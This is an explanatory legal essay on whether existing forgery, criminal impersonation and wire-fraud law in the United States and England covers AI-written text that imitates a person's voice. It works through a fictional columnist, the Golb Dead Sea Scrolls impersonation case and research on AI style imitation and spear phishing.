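# Does existing forgery and impersonation law already cover AI text written in someone's voice?

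## Text in another person's voice and the questions the law asks about it

A large language model is a program trained on an enormous body of text to continue whatever text a user gives it. It learns wording, rhythm and structure as well as facts, so the same program can write a lease, a sonnet, or an email that reads as if a particular person had sent it. People have imitated each other's writing by hand for centuries. Gupta and Ishihara (2026), in *How Well Can Large Language Models Impersonate Individual Authors?*, mention medieval political forgeries, literary hoaxes, and the murder cases of Danielle Jones and Jenny Nicholl, in which the culprits sent text messages in their victims' style to mislead investigators. With a model, someone with no skill at imitating prose can produce a rough imitation of a manager or a relative in seconds, and can go on to produce a thousand more.

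Legislators and judges developed most of the law that might apply (forgery, fraud, impersonation, defamation, the commercial use of a person's name) long before AI could write in someone's voice. Whether each law covers AI text depends on what it requires a court to find and on what somebody did with the text.

### How a model comes to write like one person

The easy way to get a model to imitate someone's writing is to paste a few of the person's emails or articles into the prompt, the text the model receives before it answers, and ask for something new in the same style. Researchers who test this use instructions that anyone could type. The prompt in *Catch Me If You Can?* (2025) contains writing samples, a summary of what the new text should cover, and a request for a result "indistinguishable from the original author's work". The prompt in *Weightless Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes the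 model as a "careful literary style imitator" and includes an instruction not to quote the samples. *Weightless Fine-Tuning* tested up to twenty excerpts per author and got its best results with five. Sawant (2026), in *PersonalBench*, tested a less direct method on bloggers. The model reads up to ten of a blogger's posts, writes a profile of the tone, vocabulary and sentence structure, and then produces new posts from the profile alone.

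The harder way is fine-tuning, training an existing model further on one person's writing, which changes its parameters. In *Can Good Writing Be Generative?*, Chakrabarty and Dhillon (2026) bought the e-books of 30 living authors and cut them into excerpts of 250 to 650 words. They had OpenAI's GPT-4o describe what happens in each excerpt, then trained the same model to produce the excerpt from the description. A user can then describe a scene the author never wrote and have the model write it in the author's style. Fine-tuning took on average 583 times as much text as prompting, even though the prompts already included twenty excerpts and a written description of the author's style.

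Fine-tuning gives a much closer likeness than prompting, but a wrongdoer will probably just use a prompt. Gupta and Ishihara designed their tests on that assumption, since prompting costs almost nothing and takes no skill. A rough likeness may also be enough, because a fake email has to fool only one busy reader who has already seen the sender's name.

### A columnist and four kinds of text

Joan Petrie is a fictional columnist who has written about housing and city politics for a New York newspaper for twenty years. Nearly all of her columns are online under her own name. Four things happen to her, each involving a different kind of text.

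- *Falsely signed text* is text that someone sends or publishes as if a named real person had written it. The newspaper's payroll office gets an email from an address one letter away from Petrie's. It has her name at the bottom and her usual dry manner, and it asks the office to pay her salary into a new bank account.
- *Labelled imitation* uses a real person's name but says, or makes plain, that the person did not write it. A writing app charges a monthly fee for "advice from Joan Petrie", and a line under each comment explains that a model generated it and that Petrie has no part in the service.
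- *Unsigned imitation* is text in a real person's recognisable style with no use of that person's name or account. An essay on rent control appears on an anonymous website. Its publisher made it by giving a model a few of her columns. Several regular readers write to ask whether it is hers.
- *Invented quotation* means words a person never said or wrote, attributed to that person inside someone else's text. A trade magazine runs an article in which Petrie calls a city official corrupt. She never said it. The article's author had a chatbot draft the piece and did not check the quotation.

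The paid app is a realistic example. In March 2026 the investigative journalist Julia Angwin sued Superhuman Platform, the company behind the editing tool Grammarly, over a feature that offered users feedback from named authors, journalists, editors and lawyers. Bloomberg Government's *Grammarly Sued Over Feature Touting Unwitting ‘Expert’ Feedback* (2026) reported that, according to the complaint, these people neither knew about the feature nor agreed to it.

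A text can easily move from one of the four kinds to another without any change to its wording. If the app's owner deletes the explanatory line, the advice becomes falsely signed text. So does the rent-control essay if its publisher adds Petrie's byline.

### Where the identity comes from

Unlike text, a phone message in Petrie's cloned voice needs no name, because her editor would recognize the voice. Cloned video can imitate her face as well. In *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*, Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2024) tested how well voice cloning works, using more than 200 speakers and the same commercial service that someone had used for a fake phone call from President Biden. In the published version, they report that listeners took the clone and the real speaker for the same person about 80% of the time.

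Anyone could have written "Please pay my salary into the new account from Friday." A payroll clerk would attribute it to Petrie if it had her name under it, came from her account, or appeared where only she would be writing, such as partway through an exchange she was already having with the payroll office. Her dry manner helps keep the clerk from growing suspicious, but the clerk could not tell from her manner alone whose salary to redirect.

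This suggests that a recording identifies a person by itself, while text does so mostly through a name, an account or the setting. If that is right, much of the older law should apply to AI text without amendment, because a false signature is false whatever wrote the words above it. Laws that depend on resemblance, as laws about faces and voices tend to, would rarely apply to a plain email. Each later section tests this claim and applies the law it covers to Petrie's case in a sentence or two.

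There is good evidence that prose can identify its author with no name attached. In *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) gave models a single unsigned text, with no web access and no list of candidates, and asked who had written it. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 named the reviewer for 55% of some 15,000 anonymous reviews from a 2020 machine-learning conference, none of which had ever been public. Months earlier, in April, Semafor's *AI tools are making online anonymity increasingly difficult* (2026) described how the writer Kelsey Piper gave an earlier Claude model unpublished 150-word passages, and the model named her every time.

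It does so only for some people, though. Claude Opus 5.5 did not name the author of any of the 91 stories by writers unknown to it, and it correctly identified the writer in fewer than 2% of texts by people it rated as wholly unfamiliar. Semafor reported the same limit for people who had published nothing under their real names. Petrie, with twenty years of columns online, is exposed, but most people whose names end up on fake emails probably are not.

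These results also concern genuine writing. An imitation may lack the features that identify the real author, and most of the prompted imitations that Gupta and Ishihara measured were far from their targets. A payroll clerk also does not check the prose of emails with a frontier model, and what the clerk believed, and why, will often matter more in court than what software could have worked out. The claim therefore still needs the word "mostly", and the unsigned essay is the hardest case for it.

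### Crimes, civil claims and what someone has to prove

American law can treat the payroll email as a crime, which is an offence against society as a whole, or as a civil wrong by one party against another. In the federal system, only the government starts a criminal case, as the U.S. Courts' *Criminal Cases* explains, and it must prove guilt beyond a reasonable doubt. A conviction can lead to prison, a fine, and restitution paid to the victim.

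In a civil case, Petrie or her newspaper would sue. The plaintiff has to show only that the claim is more likely true than not, a standard called the preponderance of the evidence. A plaintiff who wins usually gets compensation, and sometimes a court order for the other side to stop. The same email can lead to both a criminal and a civil case, but Petrie cannot make a prosecutor act, and she would have to pay for her own lawsuit.

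Both kinds of case require someone to prove a set of facts, called elements. For crimes, FindLaw's *Element* gives an act, a mental state, or a circumstance surrounding the act as the usual examples. If one element is missing, the case fails, however bad the conduct. Wire fraud is the federal crime of using electronic communications in a scheme to obtain money or property by deception, and the payroll email clearly fits that description. Suppose the sender had instead written to Petrie's editor, in her name, confessing to plagiarism, and had wanted only to humiliate her. The lie would be at least as cruel and the imitation just as good, but without a scheme to get money or property, the wire fraud charge would probably fail. A prosecutor would have to look for another crime whose elements fit.

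Intent is the most difficult element. According to Thomson Reuters' *Elements of crime*, most white-collar prosecutions hinge on whether the government can prove that the defendant meant to break the law. With AI text, the intent of the person who requested, sent or published it is what counts. Intent is easy to show for the payroll email, because asking a model to request bank details in a colleague's name is a deliberate act. It is much harder to show for the magazine article, whose author wanted a draft and got an invented quotation as well. AI systems are known to invent quotations. When Desai and colleagues had models explain how they recognised each company's prose, the explanations listed invented quotes as a trait of Google's Gemini. It would be hard to convict the article's author of a crime that requires intent to deceive. Some civil claims require less, and carelessness can be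 enough.

### State law, federal law and laws about technology

In the United States, the federal government and the states each have their own laws and courts. According to the U.S. Courts' *Comparing Federal & State Courts*, state courts hear most criminal cases and most torts, which are civil wrongs such as causing an injury, and they have the final say on what their own state's law means. Whether existing law covers AI text can therefore depend on the state. A forgery statute in New York may have different elements from one in Texas, and a writer may control the commercial use of her name in one state but have a much weaker claim in another. Federal crimes such as wire fraud apply across the country, alongside state law. The Constitution's protection of free speech limits what both federal and state law can punish.

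Few court decisions have dealt with machine-written text, but this is weak evidence about whether existing law covers it. More than 90% of federal defendants plead guilty, so most prosecutions never produce a contested ruling on what an element of the crime means.

Some laws, such as the Federal Election Campaign Act, prohibit conduct without mentioning the tools used. The act forbids candidates to fraudulently present themselves as "speaking or writing or otherwise acting" for an opponent on a matter that damages the opponent. It also forbids anyone to do so for a candidate or party to collect donations. The Federal Election Commission's *Fraudulent Misrepresentation of Campaign Authority* (2024) confirmed that the fraud can involve AI-assisted media, forged signatures "or any other means". A fake fundraising email therefore falls under the act whether a person or a model wrote it.

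The consumer group Public Citizen had petitioned for a regulation on AI in campaign ads, and it was disappointed when the Commission responded with non-binding guidance. In *FEC’s Spineless ‘Compromise’ Proposal Leaves U.S. Elections Vulnerable*, the group's co-president, Robert Weissman, argued that the existing ban on fraudulent misrepresentation already fit deepfakes exactly. He wanted a formal rule saying so.

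Other laws name a technology, which the free-speech group FIRE thinks is a mistake. It argues that established fraud and defamation law handles harmful uses of AI better than statutes that "single out neutral expressive tools", which tend to restrict lawful speech too. There is also a fair case for laws that name a technology. A law that names conduct stays useful as technology changes and can cover text even if nobody had text in mind when it passed, but anyone who invokes it must still prove every old element, including a loss of money when the real injury was to someone's reputation. A new statute can drop that element and give people clear warning of what is prohibited.

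The reach of a law aimed at a technology depends on how well its drafters defined that technology. New York's definition of deceptive media, as the New York State Bar Association quotes it, lists text but also requires an appearance that is "visually or audibly indistinguishable from reality". That test doesn't make sense for an email to a payroll office.

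## Forgery and criminal impersonation

Forgery is making a document that falsely passes as someone else's. Criminal impersonation is posing as someone else and doing something in that role. Neither crime requires a likeness of the person's face or voice, so a plain email can qualify. Both can also cover lies that have nothing to do with money, so they are the natural charges when someone sends Joan Petrie's editor a fake confession of plagiarism in her name just to humiliate her. Wire fraud probably wouldn't cover that case.

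### What makes a document a forgery

New York's basic forgery offence is section 170.05 of its Penal Law. A prosecutor must prove that the defendant "falsely" made, completed or altered a "written instrument" and intended to defraud, deceive or injure someone. The offence is a class A misdemeanor, which carries up to 364 days in jail.

Almost any email worth faking counts as a written instrument. The New York State Senate's *Forgery; definitions of terms* defines the term to include computer data that contains written matter, conveys information and could work to somebody's advantage or disadvantage.

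A person "falsely makes" an instrument if it purports to be the authentic creation of its "ostensible maker", the person it appears to come from, but that person does not exist or did not authorise it. For the payroll email, a prosecutor has to show that it appears to come from Petrie and that she did not authorise it. This test does not depend on who composed the words. If Petrie tells an assistant to have a model write to payroll in her usual manner, and approves the result, the email is not a forgery. If a stranger pieces together a fake from sentences in her old emails, it is.

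Forgery depends on who appears to have made the document, so lies about other things are not forgery. Gregory Cunningham, a consultant to a sawmill company, signed his own name on a company cheque for $195.50 to pay a personal expense, though he had no authority to sign the company's cheques. New York's highest court, the Court of Appeals, reversed his forgery conviction. Rosenblatt (2004) explained in *People v Cunningham* that the ostensible maker and the actual maker were the same man, and that lying about one's authority is a matter for the larceny statutes. Likewise, if the payroll fraudster had written under his own name and claimed that Petrie had asked him to update her bank details, he would have been lying to get money but would not have committed forgery.

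Many other states borrowed their forgery laws from the Model Penal Code, a draft criminal code that the American Law Institute published in 1962 for legislatures to adapt. Its section 224.1 covers a writing that "purports to be the act of another who did not authorize that act". Pennsylvania adopted those words in *Chapter 41* (Pennsylvania General Assembly, 1972), which requires an intent to defraud or injure, so an intent merely to deceive is not enough. The code defines a writing as broadly as New York does. In *State v. Johnson*, a Missouri court quoted the state's version, which includes printing and "any other method of recording information".

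### Legal effect, once a requirement

Forgery law used to cover much less. The New York statute in *The People v. Mann* (Rapallo, 1878) applied to a document that purported to be another person's act and to create a "pecuniary demand", meaning a claim to money. Lawmakers had promissory notes and similar documents in mind. Under such a rule, the fake confession would not be a forgery, because it gives nobody a right to anything. Even the payroll email would be doubtful, since the newspaper already owes Petrie her salary and the email changes only where the money goes.

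Today legal effect mostly determines how serious the crime is. Under the New York State Senate's *Forgery in the second degree*, the offence rises from a misdemeanor to a felony when the document is a deed, will or contract, or something else that may affect "a legal right, interest, obligation or status". A prosecutor could argue that new payment instructions affect the newspaper's obligation to Petrie. If a court disagreed, the prosecutor could still charge the misdemeanor. Missouri's courts still require a writing "capable of effecting a fraud", but an ordinary letter can meet that requirement.

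This change matters more for AI text than any recent amendment, because people mostly use models to fake ordinary correspondence, which the older rule did not cover.

### England and the document that lies about itself

In England and Wales, section 1 of the *Forgery and Counterfeiting Act 1981* makes it a crime to create a false instrument intending that somebody will accept it as genuine and, for that reason, act to their own or another person's "prejudice". The instrument can be any document, "whether of a formal or informal character". The maximum sentence is ten years.

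In *R v More* (1987), Lord Ackner held that a false instrument must tell a lie about itself. Ormerod and Laird (2021), in *Forgery*, give the example of a job applicant who invents qualifications in his letter of application. He has lied but has not forged anything, whereas a reference he writes and passes off as his employer's is a forgery. They also cite *Cade* (1914), in which the court accepted that a forged letter, apparently from an employee asking the employer for money, was a document. A payroll email that impersonates an employee to get money differs from that letter only in its medium.

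The same test excludes the magazine article with the invented quotation in which Petrie calls a city official corrupt. The article is by its named author, so it is a genuine document that contains a false statement. The Crown Prosecution Service's *Forgery and Counterfeiting* warns prosecutors that a false statement within a document does not necessarily make the document a forgery. The result is the same in New York, where the Court of Appeals has long held that misstatements unrelated to the maker's identity do not make a document a forgery.

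English law is narrower than New York's because of its "prejudice" requirement. Section 10 limits prejudice to loss of property, lost chances to earn or gain financially, giving someone a chance to earn or gain at another's expense, and acts a person does because they accepted the document as genuine while performing a duty. It does not include harm to reputation. Someone who sends Petrie's editor the fake confession so that the paper will drop her column intends her to lose earnings, which is enough. Someone who sends it to her old school friends only to shame her probably does not commit forgery in England.

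English forgery law may also exclude literary fakes. In Ormerod and Laird's view, a forged copy of Shakespeare's will sold to a collector is not an instrument, because the buyer pays for an old piece of paper and will not act on its terms. By that reasoning, an AI-written "lost story" attributed to a dead novelist would not be an instrument either, although selling it as genuine would be fraud. This is open to argument, because the Law Commission recommended an express exclusion for documents of purely historical interest and Parliament did not enact it.

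However, under section 10 of the 1981 Act, getting a machine to respond to a false document as if it were genuine counts as getting a person to accept it. A fraudster therefore does not escape liability just because the payroll office uses software, rather than a clerk, to read emails and change bank details.

### Criminal impersonation before the Golb case

Section 190.25 of New York's Penal Law makes it an offence to impersonate another person and do something in that role with intent to gain a benefit or to cheat or injure someone (New York State Senate, *Criminal impersonation in the second degree*, 2021). Another subdivision covers impersonation by website or "electronic means" with the same intent, and a third covers using another person's electronic signature. The offence is a class A misdemeanor, like basic forgery.

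For decades prosecutors mostly used criminal impersonation law in cases about money or interference with government. Abdus-Salaam (2014) collected examples in *People v. Golb*, including a man who took out a loan in his brother's name and a woman who damaged someone's car, then phoned the police posing as the car's owner to say she didn't want to press charges. The question in *Golb* was whether the offence also covered an attack on someone's reputation. The case did not involve AI, but it is the closest precedent for a falsely signed email that does harm without taking money.

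### The Dead Sea Scrolls emails

Norman Golb, a professor at the University of Chicago, believed that the Dead Sea Scrolls, ancient Jewish manuscripts found in caves near Qumran, came from libraries in Jerusalem. Most scholars think a sect that lived near the caves wrote them. When American museums began exhibiting the scrolls in 2006, Golb's son Raphael, a lawyer, decided that the organisers were ignoring his father's theory and began a long online campaign against them. Prosecutors counted 70 phony email accounts, according to The Times of Israel's *Case of Dead Sea Scrolls, online aliases ends with probation*. Much of the campaign was anonymous or used invented names, which caused him no legal trouble. He was convicted of forgery and impersonation for the accounts in the names of real scholars.

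In July 2008 Raphael Golb wrote to four scholars at the University of North Carolina, posing as Frank Cross, a retired Harvard professor. In the message he mocked Bart Ehrman, who was due to lecture at an exhibit, for having "put his foot in his mouth again".

In August Golb sent five emails as Lawrence Schiffman of New York University (NYU). Each linked to an article, which Golb had published under another name, accusing Schiffman of plagiarising Norman Golb. Writing as Schiffman, he told four of Schiffman's graduate students not to mention the scholar he was accused of plagiarising, and asked Schiffman's department to keep the article from students. He admitted to the provost and a dean that he had misrepresented Norman Golb's ideas, and begged the student newspaper not to publish anything about the matter. NYU's senior vice provost replied that he had assigned the matter to a dean for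 investigation.

That autumn Golb posed as Jonathan Seidel, a professor in Oregon. Using Seidel's name, he attacked an exhibit's curator in an email to the board of the Royal Ontario Museum and wrote to the curator to ask whether she would answer his father's criticisms. He then sent two mass mailings, to 79 and about 85 people, which called his own father's work "filth". Judges later had trouble working out why he sent the mass mailings.

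A grand jury charged him with 51 counts, and 31 went to the trial jury in 2010. The jury convicted him on 30: fourteen of criminal impersonation, ten of forgery, three of aggravated harassment, two of identity theft and one of unauthorised use of a computer. The judge sentenced him to six months in jail.

Golb argued that the emails were satire and that the accusation of plagiarism was true, but the Appellate Division, First Department rejected both arguments on his first appeal, in *People v Golb* (2013). The court reasoned that a parody has to convey both that it is the original and that it is not, and that Golb had wanted his readers to believe only the first. It did not accept truth as a defence because the state had prosecuted him for giving a false impression of who wrote the emails. In defamation law, by contrast, a true accusation is not actionable. A person who believes an accusation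 can publish it under their own name, but cannot write it as a confession in the accused's name.

### What the Court of Appeals decided in 2014

The Court of Appeals upheld nine of the impersonation counts and all ten forgery counts. It threw out the rest and held that the harassment statute, which had made it a crime to send messages likely to annoy, was unconstitutional.

The court threw out five impersonation counts. Four were for opening email accounts in the names of Schiffman, Seidel, Cross and Stephen Goranson, a library clerk at Duke University. The court held that merely creating an account "does no substantial harm to anyone". The fifth was for the email to the curator, which asked a polite question in Seidel's name and did not prove that Golb meant to injure anybody.

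The harder issue was what "injure" means. Golb had not cost anyone money or interfered with the government. He argued that if any harm could count, the statute would criminalize hurting someone's feelings under a false name. Abdus-Salaam agreed that trivial harm was not enough, but she concluded that injury to reputation was, since many people, especially academics, value their reputations at least as much as their property. She cited a passage from *Othello* about the theft of a good name. In her view, the evidence showed that Golb intended "real harm" rather than passing embarrassment.

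The court dealt with forgery in a single paragraph. It found that deceiving people by sending emails from accounts in the scholars' names, as Golb had done, was enough for forgery.

Chief Judge Jonathan Lippman, dissenting from the parts of Abdus-Salaam's opinion that upheld convictions, would have dismissed the whole indictment. He thought the evidence was more than adequate to prove impersonation as the legislature had written it, but that the statute was too broad: "It is hard to imagine any pseudonymous communication that could not be prosecuted". Limiting the crime to "real harm" did not reassure him, because the constitution protects plenty of speech that people publish under assumed names in order to do real harm. The jury had not applied that limit anyway, because the trial judge had refused to give it to them. Lippman objected to the forgery convictions for the same reason. New York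 had repealed its criminal libel law decades earlier, and he accused the majority of bringing it back under other names. In his view, the scholars could sue Golb if he had damaged their reputations.

Lawyers who followed the case had similar doubts. In *Dead Sea Scrolls Impersonation Case Convictions Partially Affirmed*, a post on Eric Goldman's blog, one writer asked why the scholars had not simply sued for defamation, and Goldman worried about how much the ruling left to prosecutors' discretion. A defamation suit would have been an awkward substitute, though, because Golb said the accusation was true and the emails made it appear to come from Schiffman himself.

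### What the federal courts did

After the trial court resentenced him to two months, Golb asked the federal courts to set his convictions aside. His best argument built on Lippman's point about the jury. In *Shuttlesworth v. City of Birmingham* (1965), the US Supreme Court held that when a state court narrows an overbroad law, an earlier conviction cannot stand if it may rest on the broad version. Golb's jurors had heard no definition of "injure", so the federal judges had to consider for each email whether the jury might have convicted him merely for annoying someone.

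A district judge vacated the two impersonation counts for the "filth" mailings in 2016. The Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit agreed in August 2017 and vacated two more. Judge Dennis Jacobs's opinion is in the appendix to Golb's later request for a Supreme Court hearing (Kuby and Rudin, *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari*). Jacobs thought the email to the museum's board was likely to cause consternation rather than harm, and he called the Cross email "so mild and puerile" that Golb might have wanted only to embarrass Ehrman. The court let the five Schiffman counts stand because the evidence that Golb meant to ruin Schiffman's reputation was overwhelming.

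The Second Circuit rejected Golb's challenge to the impersonation statute, but its ruling gives the statute only limited support. Federal judges who review a state conviction must defer to any reasonable decision by the state's courts, so the court had to decide only that New York's view was not clearly wrong.

The forgery statute fared worse, even with that deference. New York's high court had treated "deceive" as making someone believe something false, whether or not any harm could follow. Jacobs pointed out that this reading would make criminals of whistleblowers who use false names, pseudonymous product reviewers, and George Eliot. He therefore read "deceive" in a rarer sense, to cheat someone or deprive them of something by deception. Five forgery counts survived, all for the Schiffman emails. New York's courts formally still have the last word on what their statute means, but a defendant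 convicted there on the broad reading could rely on this opinion in federal court.

| What Golb did | Impersonation counts | Forgery counts |
|---|---|---|
| Five emails as Schiffman | All five survived | All five survived |
| Two mass mailings as Seidel | Both fell in 2016 | Both fell in 2017 |
| Email as Seidel to the museum's board | Fell in 2017 | Fell in 2017 |
| Email as Seidel to the curator | Fell in 2014 | Fell in 2017 |
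| Email as Cross, to four scholars | Fell in 2017 | Fell in 2017 |
| Opening four accounts | All four fell in 2014 | None |

The Supreme Court declined to hear Golb's case on February 20, 2018, according to the Biblical Archaeology Society. That April, a New York judge replaced his two-month jail sentence with three years' probation, which he had already served during his appeals.

In the petition, Kuby and Rudin argued that the emails had fooled nobody. Schiffman had testified that "no one believed" the confession, and an NYU official had been suspicious immediately, partly because the sender typed "professor" with a small "p". "That's just not how he signs his name," she told the court. Even so, the vice provost ordered an investigation, and Schiffman later said he had spent weeks refuting the claims. The argument failed because both offences depend on what the sender intended. A model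 given a few of Schiffman's real emails would probably have capitalised "professor", which would have made the emails more dangerous but would not have changed the charges.

### Online impersonation in California and Texas

Some states have a separate crime for online impersonation. Section 528.5 of California's Penal Code makes it an offence to knowingly and credibly impersonate another actual person, without consent, on a website or by other electronic means, in order to harm, intimidate, threaten or defraud someone. The maximum penalty is a year in county jail and a $1,000 fine. The victim can also sue, so Petrie would not have to wait for a prosecutor to act.

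Two of Golb's arguments would have fared differently in California. The state's definition of electronic means includes opening an email or social media account in another person's name, so a person who opens one for a harmful purpose may commit the offence before writing anything. The impersonation must also be credible, meaning that another person would reasonably believe it, or did, so testimony from the official who noticed the small "p" would have helped the defence.

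Across these statutes, a good imitation helps to prove only one element, credibility. If a model captures Petrie's dry manner, it is easier to show that the payroll clerk's belief was reasonable. In practice, the address and the request will usually matter more.

Section 33.07 of the Texas Penal Code creates two offences. The first, a felony, is using another person's "name or persona" without consent to create a web page, or to post or send messages through a website, with intent to harm, defraud, intimidate or threaten anyone. The second, usually a misdemeanor, covers emails and text messages that include someone's name, phone number, domain address or other identifying information. The sender must intend the recipient to reasonably believe that this person sent or authorised the message, and must also intend to harm or defraud someone. Texas defines harm broadly, as anything reasonably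 regarded as loss, disadvantage or injury, so both the payroll email and the fake confession should qualify.

A similar New York State Senate bill from the 2025–2026 session, the *E-impersonation prevention act*, would punish anyone who impersonates another person online to harm, intimidate, threaten or defraud "such other person". It would add threats and intimidation to the purposes that section 190.25 already covers. It is narrower than existing law in one respect, because the harm must be aimed at the person impersonated. A scammer who used Petrie's name only to cheat a stranger would be easier to charge under the current statute.

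### Whether it matters who or what composed the words

The forgery statutes depend on who appears to have made the document and whether that person authorised it, and the impersonation statutes depend on whether the defendant posed as someone else and for what purpose. None of these offences has an element about how the text was composed.

A defendant is unlikely to succeed by arguing that the model made the document and he only asked for it. Making a document has never required composing it, and someone who forges a cheque usually fills in a form that a bank designed. Ormerod and Laird remark that photocopiers, scanners and computers have already put forgery "within the reach of the artisan as well as the artist". Even if a court accepted the argument, Pennsylvania's statute also covers a person who issues or transfers a forged writing, and England has a separate offence of using one. For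 impersonation, the relevant act is normally sending the message, which the defendant did himself. The case is harder when an AI agent sends a fake message that nobody asked for, because the prosecutor must find a person who had the required intent.

AI is more likely to affect when the crime happens and how many crimes there are. A forger commits the offence by making the document with the required intent, even if he never uses it, whereas an impersonator has to do something in the assumed role. Under the wording of the statutes, someone who has a model write fifty emails from "Joan Petrie" in order to cheat her newspaper could be guilty of forgery before sending any of them. He could object that a draft in a chat window, right below the request for it, does not yet purport to be from anyone. Each of the five Schiffman emails supported one count of forgery and one of impersonation, so a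 hundred similar emails written by a model could mean two hundred counts.

Under English law, how a text was composed might matter in one situation. Section 9 of the 1981 Act treats a document as false if it purports to have been made in circumstances in which it was not made. English judges have disagreed about how broadly this applies. In *Donnelly* (1984) the Court of Appeal upheld a jeweller's forgery conviction for a valuation of jewellery that did not exist, and later courts have differed over whether that decision is compatible with *More*. Suppose a freelance writer attaches a false certificate to an article, saying she wrote it without any AI, so that an editor will pay for it. She has lied about how the document was made, which arguably meets even the strict test in *More*. In New York she would have a good defence under *Cunningham*, because she signed her own name.

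### Where both offences stop

Labelled imitation is neither forgery nor criminal impersonation. The comments from the app that sells "advice from Joan Petrie" do not purport to be hers, because each is labelled underneath as generated by a model. Anyone who removes the label and emails a comment to her editor as genuine has made a new document and is responsible for it. But the label has to be clear. Golb's lawyers argued that the absurdity of the Schiffman emails, and the link to an article that opened with a quotation from Jonathan Swift, signalled satire to an alert reader. Jacobs answered that parody "depends on somebody getting the joke", and that Golb had hoped nobody would.

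Kuby and Rudin had a better example in the commentator Tucker Carlson, who opened a website in the name of his rival Keith Olbermann and fooled a reporter by answering the reporter's emails as Olbermann. They argued that under the Golb rulings only a prosecutor's restraint would keep Carlson out of court, and that nobody can reliably tell an intent to damage a reputation from an intent to embarrass. The Golb case partly supports them, because three courts each reached a different conclusion about which of the same ten emails were criminal. But they disagreed only about the milder emails, and every court that reviewed the Schiffman emails found them criminal.

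Unsigned imitation is outside forgery too. The rent-control essay on the anonymous website has no ostensible maker except perhaps the site's owner. Some readers guessed from the style that Petrie wrote it, but that does not mean the essay purported to be hers. The publisher did not pose as her either, although he would if he wrote back to those readers as Joan. The most promising statute for a prosecutor is the Texas felony, because "persona" is broader than "name" and might conceivably include a famous way of writing. That argument would probably fail, because courts generally read ambiguous criminal statutes in the defendant's favour, as the New York court did when it vacated Golb's conviction for misusing NYU's computers.

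Falsely signed text can also be innocent. A friend who has a model write thank-you notes in Petrie's name while she is ill, without asking her, has probably "falsely made" them under New York's definition, but means no harm. The Model Penal Code's commentary, which the Iowa Supreme Court quoted in *State v. Calhoun*, treats any fictitious name as purporting to be "the act of another", so only the separate requirement of fraudulent intent protects an honest novelist who uses a pen name. English law protects her before intent is considered. In *More*, a man had opened a building society account under a false name and later signed a withdrawal form in that name. The House of Lords held that the form was not false, because the person who had opened the account really had signed it.

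The last limit is that the law does not cover trivial harm, and AI could expose this as a weakness. The courts in *Golb* judged each email separately and did not treat the mild ones as crimes. Someone could use a model to send a thousand emails in Petrie's name, each a little rude or foolish but none bad enough to be criminal by itself. Prosecutors might have charged such a campaign under the old harassment statute, but the Court of Appeals struck that statute down in *Golb*. The legislature later passed a revised version.

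## Wire fraud, identity theft and consumer protection

In the United States, federal wire fraud law covers an email written in another person's name only if the sender is after money or property, but it carries a much longer sentence than forgery. Federal identity theft law has no such limit, but the impersonation must be connected to another crime. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the federal consumer protection agency, can also sue impersonators without a criminal case. Its impersonation rule protects businesses and government bodies but not private individuals.

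### The fake finance chief

Suppose an accounts clerk at Joan Petrie's newspaper gets an email that appears to come from the paper's finance chief. It asks her to pay $48,000 to a new supplier by the end of the day. The sender had a model write it by imitating a few of the finance chief's real messages.

Under the U.S. Code's *Fraud by wire, radio, or television* (2023), a person commits wire fraud by devising a scheme to defraud and sending "writings, signs, signals, pictures, or sounds" between states or countries to carry it out. The maximum sentence is normally 20 years. In the Supreme Court's *Kousisis v. United States* (2025), Justice Amy Coney Barrett explained that the defendant must devise, or intend to devise, a scheme to obtain money or property by a false pretence, representation or promise. The lie must also be material, meaning that it matters to the person who hears it.

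The fake email meets every requirement. The sender planned to get $48,000 by pretending to be the finance chief. Under the traditional test, a lie is material if a reasonable person would attach importance to it in deciding what to do. The lie about his identity is material because no clerk would pay that sum to a stranger. The message must also cross a state or national border, and an email between two offices in the same city may do so if it passes through a server in another state.

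Wire fraud consists of sending a message to carry out a fraudulent scheme, so the sender is guilty even if the recipient deletes the message without being deceived. The statute also covers anyone who "causes" a transmission, which includes someone who tells an AI agent to write and send an email for the scheme.

### How well AI-written phishing works

Phishing is sending messages that trick people into clicking a link, revealing a password or paying money. The FBI classes phishing that impersonates a finance chief as business email compromise. In 2024 its Internet Crime Complaint Center received 21,442 complaints of business email compromise, with reported losses of about $2.77 billion. The FBI did not count AI-written emails separately, so these figures don't show how much AI has added to the crime.

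Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns*, sent phishing emails to 101 participants in four groups and counted who clicked a link. Untargeted emails had a click rate of 12%. Personalised emails had a rate of 54%, whether human experts wrote them or an AI system researched and wrote them with no human help. When a person could correct the AI's work, the rate was 56%. The information the system gathered about its targets was accurate and useful in 88% of cases.

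In an earlier experiment by some of the same researchers, with 112 participants, between 30% and 44% of people clicked on emails written by GPT-4, compared with between 69% and 79% for emails that people designed by hand using a set of rules about what makes a message convincing. The two studies are not directly comparable, but AI seems to have gone from clearly worse than skilled humans to about as good.

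The 2024 study had roughly 25 people in each group, too few to detect a small difference between the AI and the experts. Clicking a link is also a much smaller step than paying $48,000 to a new supplier, which many companies would not do without a second approval. But today's models are much stronger than the ones in either test, and the bigger change is probably the lower cost. A human expert has to research each target separately, whereas software can do it for thousands of people. That allows many more of these emails to be sent, but it doesn't affect whether any one of them is a crime.

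### What counts as money or property

Louis Ciminelli's construction company won a $750 million development project in Buffalo after he and his associates secretly wrote the bidding requirements to suit the company. Prosecutors argued that he had deprived the nonprofit in charge of the bidding of information it needed to decide how to spend its money, a theory the federal appeals court in New York had accepted for decades. They could have argued instead that the contract was the property he was after. A jury convicted him, and the judge sentenced him to 28 months in prison.

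In *Ciminelli v. United States* (2023), the Supreme Court unanimously reversed a fraud conviction. Justice Clarence Thomas wrote that the fraud statutes protect only traditional property interests, which do not include a right to information needed to make a decision. He warned that recognizing such a right could make almost any deceptive act a federal crime, including many that states have traditionally handled through contract and tort law.

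Thomas also wrote that until the 1980s, lower courts let prosecutors use the fraud statutes to protect interests such as privacy and the public's right to an honest election. The Supreme Court ended this in *McNally v. United States* (1987). Congress responded by restoring protection for only one of those interests, the right to "honest services", which today covers bribes and kickbacks.

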